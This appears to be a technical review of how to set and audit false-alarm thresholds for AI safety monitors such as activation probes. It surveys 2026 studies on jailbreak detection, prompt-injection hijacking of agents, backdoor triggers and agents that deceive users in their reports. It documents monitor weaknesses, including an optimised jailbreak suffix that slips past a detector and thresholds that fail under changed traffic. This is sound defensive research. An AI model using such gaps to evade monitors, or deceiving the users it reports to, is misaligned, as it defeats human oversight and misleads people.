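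A standard formula from survey statistics measures the loss of information. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between false alarms at two turns of the same conversation. For a fixed threshold and conversations of $k$ turns, the variance of the observed FPR per turn is

$$1+(k-1)\rho$$

times what it would be for independent turns. With $\rho$ = 0.1, the 10,000 turns are about as informative as 480 independent ones. With $\rho$ = 0.5, they are worth about 100. The additional turns are still useful for training the probe, but a larger calibration set requires more conversations.

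### Accumulating evidence

The maximum depends only on the highest score, so it can miss a long run of moderately suspicious ones, whereas sequential tests combine the scores. A test martingale for a hypothesis, here that the conversation is harmless, is a sequence of non-negative numbers $E_0, E_1, E_2, \dots$ that starts at 1. If the hypothesis is true, the expected next value, given everything observed so far, equals the current value. The sequence behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with one dollar and plays fair games. A supermartingale also allows unfavorable games, where the expected next value is below the current one. An e-process is a sequence that never exceeds some test martingale, so each of its values is an e-value, the kind of evidence e-BH uses for batches.

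Ville's inequality limits how often a large value occurs by chance:

$$\Pr\big(E_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } t\big) \le \alpha.$$

To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching $1/\alpha$ dollars. If this happened with probability greater than $\alpha$, the gambler's average wealth would exceed $\alpha \times 1/\alpha = 1$ dollar, which is impossible in a fair game. The bound covers all times at once, so a monitor can check $E_t$ after every step and stop at any point, even if the length of the conversation isn't known in advance. The threshold $1/\alpha$ also requires no calibration data, provided that the sequence is an e-process.

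The natural choice for $E_t$ is a likelihood ratio: the probability density of the scores so far among harmful conversations divided by their density among harmless ones. Sadhuka and colleagues prove that, on harmful conversations, the expected logarithm of this ratio grows faster than that of any other e-process. But both densities are unknown.

Their method, e-valuator, was designed to catch agent runs that will end in a wrong answer. It estimates the ratio with a separate classifier for each step. The estimated ratio is generally not a martingale, so the threshold $1/\alpha$ loses its guarantee. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore offer a second version, which records the highest estimated ratio in each successful run of a separate calibration set and chooses the threshold with the binomial sum. Its guarantee comes from calibration on one maximum per run, while martingale theory contributes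 a better score.

### Does accumulation beat a single threshold?

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, compared both versions of e-valuator with a much simpler method, the CRC monitor. (CRC stands for conformal risk control, a generalisation of the conformal threshold to other kinds of error.) The CRC monitor raises an alarm when any score crosses a fixed threshold. In the notation used here, it takes the loosest threshold for which

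$$\frac{1+\#\{\text{harmless calibration sequences with an alarm}\}}{n+1} \le \alpha,$$

which is the ordinary conformal rule applied to maxima. They also tested a stricter version with a calibration-conditional guarantee.

One experiment monitored Claude Haiku 4.5 and a small Mistral model as they solved mathematics problems. Claude solved 90% of them and Mistral solved 26%. A separate model scored each step of the solutions. Over ten runs, every method kept its false alarm rate within its guarantee except the version of e-valuator that uses Ville's threshold, which exceeded targets of 5% and 10% on Mistral's solutions. Errors in the estimated ratio could explain this.

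The e-valuators caught more of the wrong solutions than the simple thresholds, but much later. The thresholds raised their alarms about halfway through a solution on average. On FineHarm, a collection of harmful and harmless answers, the simple thresholds caught the most harmful cases, nearly all of them. On conversations in which people had tried to make a model misbehave, the calibrated e-valuator caught the most, but fewer than 80%. Schirmer and colleagues attribute the gap between the data sets to the scores, which on FineHarm came from a classifier trained for that task.

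Accumulating evidence therefore has no consistent advantage in these experiments, and a single threshold on maxima is a sensible starting point for an activation probe. But the experiments used targets from 5% to 50%, far above the rates needed for rare harms, and the scores didn't come from activations. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the separate model with Mistral's own token probabilities, the share of wrong solutions caught at a 30% target fell from over 90% to about 50%. An activation probe might do better than token probabilities because it learns from labels.

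### Limiting needless interventions

A monitor can also change the text as the model writes it. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) defines $V_t$ as the probability that the finished answer will be safe, given the prompt and the first $t$ tokens. The filter blocks every next token that would bring $V_t$ below a limit $c$ and samples from the rest in proportion to their original probabilities. If the filter uses the true values of $V_t$, it never makes a safe answer less likely. An intervention is needless if the model's original answer would have been safe.

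The odds of an unsafe ending, divided by the same odds at the start, are

$$\frac{(1-V_t)/V_t}{(1-V_0)/V_0}.$$

Among answers that turn out safe, this ratio is a test martingale, so Ville's inequality limits how often $V_t$ falls below $c$ along the way. If $u$ is the share of all the model's original answers that are unsafe, the resulting bound simplifies to

$$\Pr(\text{needless intervention} \mid \text{safe answer}) \le \frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{u}{1-u}.$$

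With $u$ = 1%, the filter would alter at most 1.0% of safe answers at $c$ = 0.5 and at most 0.11% at $c$ = 0.1. The bound tightens as unsafe answers become rarer, whereas the false share of alarms at a fixed FPR rises.

In practice, $V_t$ has to come from a trained classifier, so the proof no longer applies. Einbinder and colleagues choose $c$ by conformal risk control on held-out safe answers. As with e-valuator, the practical guarantee depends on having calibration data that is exchangeable with live traffic.

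### Testing a whole stream of requests

Sequential tests can also show whether a stream of separate requests has changed. *SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies limited-purpose services, such as a travel-booking assistant. A linear probe on one layer scores each request, and a conformal threshold rejects about 5% of in-scope requests. An e-process $E_t$ then tests whether the stream's rejection rate is higher than that. Each rejection multiplies $E_t$ by $r_1/r_0$, and each acceptance multiplies it by $(1-r_1)/(1-r_0)$, where $r_0$ is the highest rejection rate expected on in-scope requests and $r_1$ is a higher rate chosen in advance.

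Li and colleagues set $r_0$ at slightly over 5%, $r_1$ at 30% and α at 1%, so the test certifies a change when the evidence $E_t$ reaches 100. A rejection multiplies the evidence by about 6 and an acceptance multiplies it by about 0.74, so three rejections in a row from the start are enough to certify a change. If fewer than about 15% of requests are rejected, the evidence tends to shrink over time.

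The experiments covered seven language models on six kinds of stream, with five random splits and 20 orderings of each stream. The table gives the linear probe's averages from the comparison of ways to score the selected layer.

| In-scope requests | Test stream | AUROC | Requests rejected | Streams certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | German-English translation data | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
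| Newsgroup posts | A language inference task | 0.75 | 40% | 85% |
| Travel questions | Banking questions | 0.98 | 94% | 100% |
| Some banking topics | Other banking topics | 0.45 | 4% | 1% |
| Some banking topics | Paraphrases on the same topics | 0.60 | 13% | 40% |
| Film reviews | More film reviews | 0.50 | 6% | 2% |

The false certificates in the last row averaged 2%, close to the 1% limit given the variation between splits. The test also certified 40% of the paraphrase streams, even though their requests have the same meaning as the in-scope ones. A certificate means that the stream is unusual according to the probe, which can happen when only the wording changes. On the newsgroup task, some other scoring methods reached an AUROC above 0.80 but rejected none of the out-of-scope requests at the conformal threshold.

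This kind of test is better at detecting a wave of attacks than isolated ones. Suppose a probe has an FPR of 0.1% and a TPR of 80%, and one request in 10,000 is harmful. Harmful requests then raise the alarm rate only from 0.100% to 0.108%. Even with the best choice of $r_1$, the evidence would take about 1.5 million requests to reach 100 at its average rate of growth. The operator would also have to know the probe's FPR very precisely.

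### When every p-value uses the same calibration set

The e-process in SCOPE assumes that an in-scope request is rejected with probability at most $r_0$, regardless of earlier decisions. The conformal guarantee doesn't establish this, because it averages over calibration sets. If a monitor has just rejected ten of 50 harmless requests, its calibration set was probably unlucky, and the next harmless request is more likely to be rejected too. With a 5% target, Li and colleagues report rejecting between 1.1% and 8.6% of in-scope requests across five data sets, although some of this variation comes from the test samples.

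With 100 calibration requests, about one calibration set in 20 gives a threshold that rejects 9% or more of in-scope requests. SCOPE would set $r_0$ at about 6% in this case. If the true rejection rate is 9%, the bound on false certificates over an endless stream rises from 1% to about 6%.

Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, measured a larger effect for a product of bets on conformal p-values. At a nominal level of 5%, it raised alarms on about 18.4% of streams in which the hypothesis was true. Adding a margin from the DKWM inequality to every p-value eliminated these alarms. The adjusted test's total false alarm probability is provably at most α + δ, where δ is the chance that the margin is too small for the calibration set drawn. With both at 5%, the bound is 10%. The drawback is that each bet then loses about 22% of the accumulated evidence on average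 when the hypothesis is true.

SCOPE needs a limit at only one threshold, so an operator can avoid such a large margin. If the requests are independent and the operator chooses the threshold with the binomial sum, using $r_0$ as the target, the total risk is again at most α + δ.

Another solution is to add each request to the calibration set after testing it. Vovk showed that randomised p-values computed this way are independent if all the requests are exchangeable, so a product of fair bets on them is a test martingale. But this would also add harmful requests that the monitor misses, so a slow rise in attacks could raise the threshold.

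### Detecting a new source of attacks

Qian and colleagues designed their main detector, Persist-3, to recognise when a stream of attack prompts comes from a jailbreak method outside a known collection. For each known method, the detector computes a conformal p-value from each prompt's activations and averages $-\ln p$ over the last ten prompts. The method with the smallest average best explains the recent prompts. The detector raises an alarm when the smallest average stays above a threshold for three consecutive prompts. The decision depends only on the last 12 prompts, so prompts from an earlier source soon stop affecting it.

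The experiments covered eleven attack methods and four language models, with one method at a time held out as the unseen source. Each stream had 1,000 prompts, and the streams that tested detection switched to the unseen source halfway through. Persist-3 raised no alarm on 1,835 streams from a single known source and detected 45.8% of switches to an unseen one. SR-DKW, which accumulates adjusted evidence over the whole stream, also raised no false alarms and detected 64.8%. Accumulating evidence from unadjusted p-values detected 72.0% but raised eight false alarms. Switches were much harder to detect when the unseen method closely resembled a known one.

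The threshold for Persist-3 comes from validation streams rather than a proof. With this threshold and 100 calibration prompts per method, the theoretical bound on the false alarm probability is about 8% per decision, which is too high to be useful over 1,000 prompts. The 1,835 test streams also drew on a limited pool of prompts, so they provide less evidence than independent streams would. On a second split of the same pool, Persist-3 raised ten false alarms in 2,425 streams.

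Qian and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks with an existing filter in place. Once Persist-3 raised an alarm, the system escalated every later prompt in the stream. This increased the share of successful attacks that the system intercepted from 39.7% to 47.1% with one filter and from 30.4% to 37.4% with another, assuming escalation always prevents the harmful answer.

Persist-3 tests the hypothesis that the prompts come from a known attack method, so these false alarms occur on known attacks rather than harmless traffic. A stream of ordinary questions would probably fit none of the methods and also raise an alarm. Persist-3 therefore needs another detector to select likely attacks first, and the FPR on harmless users depends on that detector.

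### Spending an error budget over an endless stream

Unlike the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, online rules for the false discovery rate (FDR) decide on each input as it arrives and never revise the decision. LORD, which Adel Javanmard and Andrea Montanari introduced, gives the $t$-th input its own level $\alpha_t$ and raises an alarm if the p-value is at most that level. The levels draw on a budget, and each alarm adds to it. In a later version of the rule, the levels always satisfy

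$$\frac{\alpha_1+\dots+\alpha_t}{\max(R_t, 1)} \le q,$$

where $R_t$ is the number of alarms so far. The sum estimates the number of false alarms on the assumption that every input is harmless. SAFFRON, by Aaditya Ramdas and colleagues, charges the budget only for inputs with large p-values and scales up the charge to compensate. As with Storey's correction, this helps when many inputs are positive.

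When harms are rare, these rules can lose the ability to raise an alarm because the calibration set is too small. Before the first alarm, LORD's levels add up to at most $q$, and with $n$ calibration negatives, an alarm is possible only when the level is at least $1/(n+1)$. At most $q(n+1)$ inputs can therefore raise the first alarm, which is 1,000 inputs for 9,999 calibration negatives and $q$ = 10%. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, the detector will probably be unable to raise alarms by the time the first harmful request arrives. SAFFRON has nearly the same limit when almost every input is harmless.

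The standard proofs for both rules require each negative's p-value to remain valid given the earlier decisions, and the bound on the FDR itself also requires independent p-values. Conformal p-values with a shared calibration set don't satisfy these conditions. Aaron Fisher extended the proofs in 2021 to a form of positive dependence, but the resulting bound would still hold only on average over calibration sets. The adjusted p-values of Bates and colleagues solve the problem for independent inputs, but they can't get as small as unadjusted ones. At 90% confidence, they would reduce the 1,000 inputs in the example to about 217.

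Online rules also need one p-value per alarm unit. If an operator enters every turn of a conversation separately, the p-values are strongly dependent, and one odd but harmless conversation can produce dozens of false alarms. A p-value based on the conversation's highest score avoids this, but it isn't final until the conversation ends.

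## Tests on data unlike the calibration data

Random splits can't show how a threshold behaves on new kinds of traffic, so several studies from 2026 tested detectors on tasks, users or text sources that were missing from their calibration data. Most of the detectors either raised far more false alarms than their target allowed or stayed within it but missed most positives.

### Three causes of failure

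A detector can fail at a low false positive rate (FPR) for three reasons, each with its own remedy.

| Cause | Typical sign | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few calibration negatives | No threshold qualifies, or the observed FPR is far below the target | Count the independent negatives before testing | Collect more negatives |
| Overlapping scores | Many missed positives even when the observed FPR matches the target | Find the true positive rate (TPR) at the threshold that gives the test negatives the target FPR | Improve the detector |
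| Changed data | An observed FPR above the target by more than chance allows | Compare the ranks of calibration and test negatives | Recalibrate on current data |

Gao makes the same distinction, using the terms tail identifiability, tail separability and transport. One cause can also be mistaken for another. For example, a small calibration set requires a stricter threshold, which makes a detector miss positives, and these misses can look like the result of overlapping scores.

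### An audit of four monitors

Gao audited activation monitors in four settings:

- High-stakes inputs, from the benchmark by McKenzie and colleagues.
- Refusals, where the monitor predicts whether the small model Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request before it writes anything.
- AgentDojo, a benchmark in which text planted in a tool's output tries to hijack an agent. The monitor reads the agent's activations just after the planted text arrives and predicts whether the agent will carry out the attacker's goal.
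- ST-WebAgentBench, where an agent operates customer-management software in a browser. The monitor predicts before each action whether the task will fail.

Each setting had one monitor based on activations, one based on the visible text and related information, and a joint monitor that combined the two. The thresholds came from the binomial sum, with 95% confidence that the true FPR was below 5% or 10%. In the two agent settings, Gao fixed the models and thresholds in advance and used the test data once. The other two analyses were retrospective because earlier results on those benchmarks were known.

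The table gives the results for the joint monitors.

| Setting | Calibration negatives | AUROC | FPR, 5% budget | TPR, 5% budget | FPR, 10% budget | TPR, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | 69 | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64.2% | 2.3% | 74.2% |
| Refusals | 372 | 0.935 | 2.4% | 71.9% | 9.1% | 78.2% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 0.799 | 0% | 2.6% | 20.0% | 57.9% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold |

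Gao had required a TPR of at least 80% at both budgets, and no monitor reached it. Gao chose that minimum for the project, and an operator with a second stage of review might accept a lower one.

On high-stakes inputs, the small calibration set accounts for part of the shortfall. With 69 negatives, the threshold for the 5% budget had to be the highest calibration score. That threshold detected 64% of positives at an observed FPR of only 0.7%. The threshold for the 10% budget detected 74% at an observed FPR of 2.3%. A threshold with an FPR of 5% on the same test data would be lower than either, so it would detect at least 74%.

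Most of the missed refusals scored too close to requests that the model answered. For the activation monitor, an ordinary quantile threshold at 5%, without the margin for 95% confidence, would have raised the TPR only from 71.9% to 74.8%. Of the 969 test requests, 207 also appeared in the official training set. On the 762 that Gao classed as unseen, the joint monitor still caught 70.7% of refusals at the 5% budget, so the duplicates don't explain its detection rate.

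Training the refusal monitor specifically for low FPRs had mixed results. One version lowered the AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918 but raised the TPR at the 10% budget from 77.8% to 81.1%, with fewer false alarms. A similar attempt for the 5% budget reduced the TPR from 71.9% to 57.4%. Gao treats both as exploratory, because the test results were already known.

On ST-WebAgentBench, the calibration set was too small. With only 23 independent negatives, the lowest FPR that can be certified at 95% confidence is 12.2%, so the monitor abstained at both budgets, and Gao doesn't count its lack of false alarms as a success. This shortage is easy to miss because the data set has so many steps. The test portion alone contained 2,237 scored steps, but they came from 173 usable runs, which were variants of a much smaller number of tasks.

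The audit also tested whether adding activations to a text monitor improves detection. In principle, activations contain no information beyond the visible text, because a frozen model computes them from that text, but a small classifier can read them more easily. At the 5% budget, the joint monitor caught 26 percentage points more high-stakes inputs than the text monitor, and 11 points more refusals. On AgentDojo, adding activations gave no improvement.

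### False alarms on AgentDojo

In the AgentDojo test, each alarm unit was a security case of ten attempts at the same task. The test had 75 cases with at least one safe attempt and 38 with at least one successful attack. Thirty-one cases had both, so they counted as negatives for their safe attempts and as positives for their unsafe ones.

A monitor that averaged activations over the whole request had the highest AUROC in this setting, 0.922, so an operator choosing by AUROC would have picked it. At the 5% budget it caught none of the 38 positive cases, and at the 10% budget it caught four. These results aren't quite comparable, because AUROC measures how well the monitor ranks single attempts, while the threshold comes from the highest harmless score in each case.

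The main activation monitor, which read only the last token of the request, instead raised more false alarms than expected. Its threshold for the 10% budget was the fifth-highest of 100 calibration scores. Such a threshold has an average FPR of 5/101, or about 5%, so Gao should have seen about four false alarms among the 75 test negatives but saw 14, an FPR of 18.7%. The joint monitor and the text monitor each had 15, or 20.0%.

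To see whether bad luck could explain this, pool the 100 calibration and 75 test negatives and rank all 175 by score. At least 14 test negatives exceed the fifth-highest calibration score exactly when at least 14 of the top 18 scores belong to test negatives. If the cases are exchangeable, every set of 18 is equally likely to hold the top places. On average it would contain 7.7 test negatives, and the probability of 14 or more is

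$$\sum_{j=14}^{18}\frac{\binom{75}{j}\binom{100}{18-j}}{\binom{175}{18}} \approx 0.0017.$$

Gao gets the same number from a beta-binomial distribution. The true FPR of the threshold follows a Beta(5, 96) distribution, and given that rate, the number of false alarms is binomial. This allows for bad luck in both the calibration set and the test set. Tied scores can only lower the probability of that many false alarms.

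Gao concludes that the distribution changed between calibration and test. The calibration and test cases came from different user tasks, and scores varied between kinds of task. At the 5% budget, every detection came from tasks involving Slack, a workplace chat program. The text monitor's FPR was 14% on those tasks and 2.7% overall.

Dependence between cases could also contribute. AgentDojo builds several cases from one user task by combining it with different attacks. If these cases score alike, the 175 negatives are not fully exchangeable, and 14 false alarms are less surprising than calculated. Part of the problem would then be that the calibration set has too few independent user tasks.

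The change affected only part of the score range. None of the 75 test negatives exceeded the second-highest calibration score, which was the threshold for the 5% budget. All 14 false alarms at the 10% budget therefore scored between the second- and fifth-highest calibration scores. Testing only at the 5% budget would not have revealed that the data had changed.

The activation monitor caught only two of the 38 positive cases at the 5% budget, and the reason is less clear. With unlimited calibration data of the same kind, the threshold would have settled near the fifth-highest score, where the monitor caught 20 positive cases but had an FPR of 18.7% on the test cases. A threshold with a 5% FPR on the test cases would lie between that one and the one used, and would catch between two and 20 positive cases. All three causes may have contributed.

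The number of attempts counted as one unit also affected the results. When Gao recalibrated the joint monitor for one, three or five attempts, its FPR at the 10% budget was between 10.6% and 11.8%, compared with 20.0% for ten attempts. With one attempt per case, its TPR ranged from 0% to 95.7%, depending on which of the ten random seeds supplied the attempt. A result for one retry policy is therefore weak evidence of how the monitor will perform under another.

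The audit has one author and small samples. AgentDojo had 38 positive test cases, two fewer than the minimum set in advance, and ST-WebAgentBench had 28 negative test tasks, one fewer than its minimum. The activation monitor detected 20 of the 38 positive cases, a rate with a 95% confidence interval of 36% to 69%. Both agent tests used one layer of one 7-billion-parameter model, and AgentDojo covered a single attack. Others can recompute the published figures from saved scores, but they can't regenerate the agents' behavior or activations from the released files. Gao doesn't claim that activation monitors fail in general, and the audit can't show how often they fail because its four settings were picked by hand.

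### Curated prompts and real users

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested the common shortcut of calibrating on a public set of curated instructions and then monitoring real users. They set thresholds for a 5% FPR on 200 prompts from Dolly, one such set, and measured the FPR on 500 harmless prompts each from ToxicChat and WildChat, two collections of real chatbot traffic. They also recalibrated on about 1,000 other ToxicChat prompts, for FPRs of 5% and 1%.

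The detectors included a linear probe, three other methods that use a model's internal signals, and a text-based baseline. The table gives the linear probe's results on four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Detection rates are averages over twelve jailbreak families.

| Model | FPR on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | FPR on WildChat, Dolly threshold | Detection, Dolly threshold | Detection, recalibrated at 5% | Detection, recalibrated at 1% |
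|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 23.2% | 95.4% | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 17.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 25.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% | 28.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 15.2% | 76.5% | 40.3% | 18.8% |

Thresholds set on curated prompts produced two to five times as many false alarms as intended. The calibration set was small, but Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that chance alone would push the observed FPR above about 9% only one time in 20, and all eight FPRs in the table are higher than that. When they calibrated one of the other detectors on equally small samples of ToxicChat, the FPR stayed below the one from calibrating on Dolly, so the source of the prompts mattered more than their number.

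The probe's training may explain part of the excess. Its 800 harmless training examples included 300 from Dolly. The calibration prompts were new, as the conformal proof requires, but they also came from Dolly, which the probe had been trained to score low. This can't be the whole explanation, because the text-based baseline used no such examples and also exceeded its target on both collections of real traffic. Labelling errors may also account for some of the excess on WildChat, since harmless prompts were labelled automatically, but removing prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference.

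Recalibrating on real traffic brought the FPR close to the target and showed how much the scores overlap. On Vicuna, detection at the 5% FPR budget fell from 76.5% to 40.3%. The Dolly threshold had achieved the higher rate only at an FPR three times the target. At the 1% budget, none of the four internal detectors averaged more than 41.6% detection on any model, although AUROCs reached 0.962.

Averages over attack families also hide large gaps. One family, SAA, adds an optimised string of characters to a harmful request. MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's activations with stored harmless and malicious examples, had an AUROC of 0.942 on SAA prompts with Llama-2. It caught 11.4% of them at an observed FPR of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. Their scores were bunched just below the threshold for the lower FPR, probably in part because the released prompts all share the same underlying request.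 But when the string was added to 850 different requests, MTK still caught only 11.2% of them, compared with 93.5% without the string.

Changing the stored examples can sometimes fix such a gap, but adding calibration data can't. On Llama-3, Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 800 malicious examples with prompts in the style of SAA. Detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of both SAA and the other families. An operator who adds examples of a new attack therefore has to recalibrate the threshold and retest every other family.

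These experiments used older, small models and attackers who did not try to evade the detector. A detection means that the detector flagged an attack prompt, whether or not the attack would have worked.

### The same failure without a probe

Changed data can defeat a threshold on any kind of score. Two studies of detectors that don't read activations show this in different ways.

*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) studies a guardrail that looks for malicious instructions spreading from one AI agent to another. The guardrail compares an agent's reply with the documents the agent retrieved, and raises an alarm if the texts are too similar. Xiao set the threshold to allow at most three alarms on the 192 legitimate email replies used for calibration. Because the highest scores were tied, this threshold produced no alarms on those replies. On 192 legitimate replies with new request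 templates and document formats, the guardrail raised 15 false alarms (7.8%) for one language model and 69 (35.9%) for another.

The 192 replies came from only 24 request templates, eight per template. If replies to the same template tend to score alike, the sample is closer to 24 independent replies than to 192, and zero alarms among 24 would rule out only rates above about 12%. The small number of templates could therefore explain the 7.8%, but not the 35.9%. In an earlier experiment where the calibration and test replies shared templates, the calibrated threshold produced no false alarms in testing, which points to the new templates or formats as the cause.

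The scores of attacks and legitimate replies also overlapped heavily. Users often have good reason to ask an agent to quote a document or reuse a template, and these replies resemble their sources more closely than a reworded attack resembles its source. For the first model, the calibrated threshold caught only one of 19 replies that passed working instructions to later agents. The default threshold caught 11, but it also flagged 36% of legitimate replies.

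Wen, Salem and colleagues (2026) found almost the opposite in *SpecGuard*. The scores separated well, but the baseline moved. SpecGuard detects backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a secret trigger activates. It uses speculative decoding, which speeds up a large language model by having a smaller model propose tokens for the large model to accept or reject. When a trigger activates a backdoor, the large model usually rejects more of the proposals, so a low acceptance rate is suspicious.

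On clean inputs, the average acceptance rate ranged from about 68% for summaries to 83% for mathematics problems. A threshold calibrated on mathematics could therefore flag many harmless summaries, but Wen and colleagues don't give FPRs for thresholds moved between domains, so the size of the effect is unknown. The AUROC within each domain remained high, at 0.874 for summaries and at least 0.965 for chat, code and mathematics. They recommend recalibrating on representative traffic rather than training a new detector. An operator who can recognise the domain automatically could instead use a separate threshold for each.

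### What probes catch at low false positive rates

Few studies report a probe's detection rate at an FPR near 1%, and fewer report it at lower FPRs. The table lists the main results for probes that use only activations.

| Study | Target | AUROC | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKenzie and colleagues | High-stakes conversations | above 0.91 | 1% | 43% |
| Gao | High-stakes inputs | 0.945 | 1.0% observed | 50% |
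| Gao | Refusals | 0.934 | 1.8% observed | 72% |
| Tehabsim and colleagues | Jailbreaks, linear probe on four models | 0.88–0.95 | 1% target | 19–42% |

McKenzie and colleagues compared the probe with language models that they prompted or fine-tuned for the same task. At an FPR of 1%, the best of these models caught 55% of positive cases and the probe caught 43%. The researchers conclude that neither probes nor most of the alternatives could work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. A detector that passes suspicious conversations to a second stage can have a higher FPR, and the probes caught many more cases at FPRs of 20% to 40%.

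Single words caused some of the errors. The probe classified a harmless message about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but not when the word "emergency" was removed. Such errors make the scores of harmless and high-stakes messages overlap, and better training might reduce that overlap. The probe was trained on synthetic conversations, and adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the data it would monitor improved its average AUROC. With more examples, its average AUROC exceeded that of the best prompted model. These gains don't show how much the TPR would rise at an FPR of 1%.

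*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applies probes to a newer task, detecting deception. The researchers gave agents everyday tasks in simulated applications and put them under pressure, for example with a notice from an authority or a corrupted file. A language model then judged whether each agent's report to the user contradicted the record of its actions. The researchers couldn't access the activations of the commercial Gemini models that wrote the reports, so they replayed the transcripts through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained the probes on its activations.

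The probe for false statements had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 18.9% of deceptive runs at an FPR of 1%, 56.8% at 2% and all of them at 5%. With so steep a rise, a small error in the threshold could greatly change the detection rate. The 18.9% is also uncertain because it represents only seven of 37 deceptive runs, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8% to 35%.

These results are less favorable than they appear, because the FPR is per turn and the TPR is per run. Runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. If false alarms at different turns were independent, an FPR of 1% per turn would interrupt about 15% of honest runs of that length, and 2% would interrupt about 28%. Zhang and colleagues call the experiment preliminary. A separate calibration on the highest score of each honest run would give the probe's TPR at an FPR of 1% per run.

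The studies from 2026 don't show a clear improvement on the 43% that McKenzie and colleagues reported in 2025. The closest comparison is Gao's activation monitor, which caught 50% of high-stakes inputs at an observed FPR of 1.0%. But that test used a different selection of data from the benchmark, and the observed FPR is uncertain. The other studies looked for different properties in different models. None of them gives a detection rate at an FPR of 0.1%, where a strict operator might want to set the threshold.

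### What developers disclose

Google and Anthropic have both described probes they built for real traffic. Their published methods for setting thresholds provide neither a conformal guarantee nor a bound on the false discovery rate. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* sets thresholds by minimising a weighted error on validation data, with the most weight on false alarms on ordinary requests, though the thresholds in the live product may differ.

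The validation data also differed from the traffic a deployed probe would see. It contained short requests and short attacks, but no long documents, multi-turn conversations, or harmless requests chosen for their resemblance to attacks. The test data included all of these. Long inputs were particularly difficult. Attention probes, which weight tokens by their apparent importance, raised too many false alarms on long inputs after training on short ones. Changing how the probe combines its token scores improved its accuracy on long inputs, and the researchers also recommend training on varied data.

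They also combined a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe classified the clearest cases in both directions, and the language model handled the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total. The combination had a lower weighted error than either part alone, although the uncertainty was large. This can reduce errors where the probe's scores overlap. But the probe still flags the highest-scoring documents by itself, so a harmless document that scores very high because of its length would never reach the language model.

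Anthropic's month-long test on real queries comes closer to measuring an FPR on live traffic than the thresholds that Cunningham and colleagues set on WildChat, and it is better evidence about false alarms because it used the traffic that the system was built to monitor. The system refused 0.05% of all queries, including any harmless ones it refused by mistake. If at least 99% of the traffic was harmless, the FPR of the probe and second classifier together was at most about 0.051% that month. The low rate is mostly due to the second classifier, since the probe alone flagged roughly a hundred times as many queries as the system refused.
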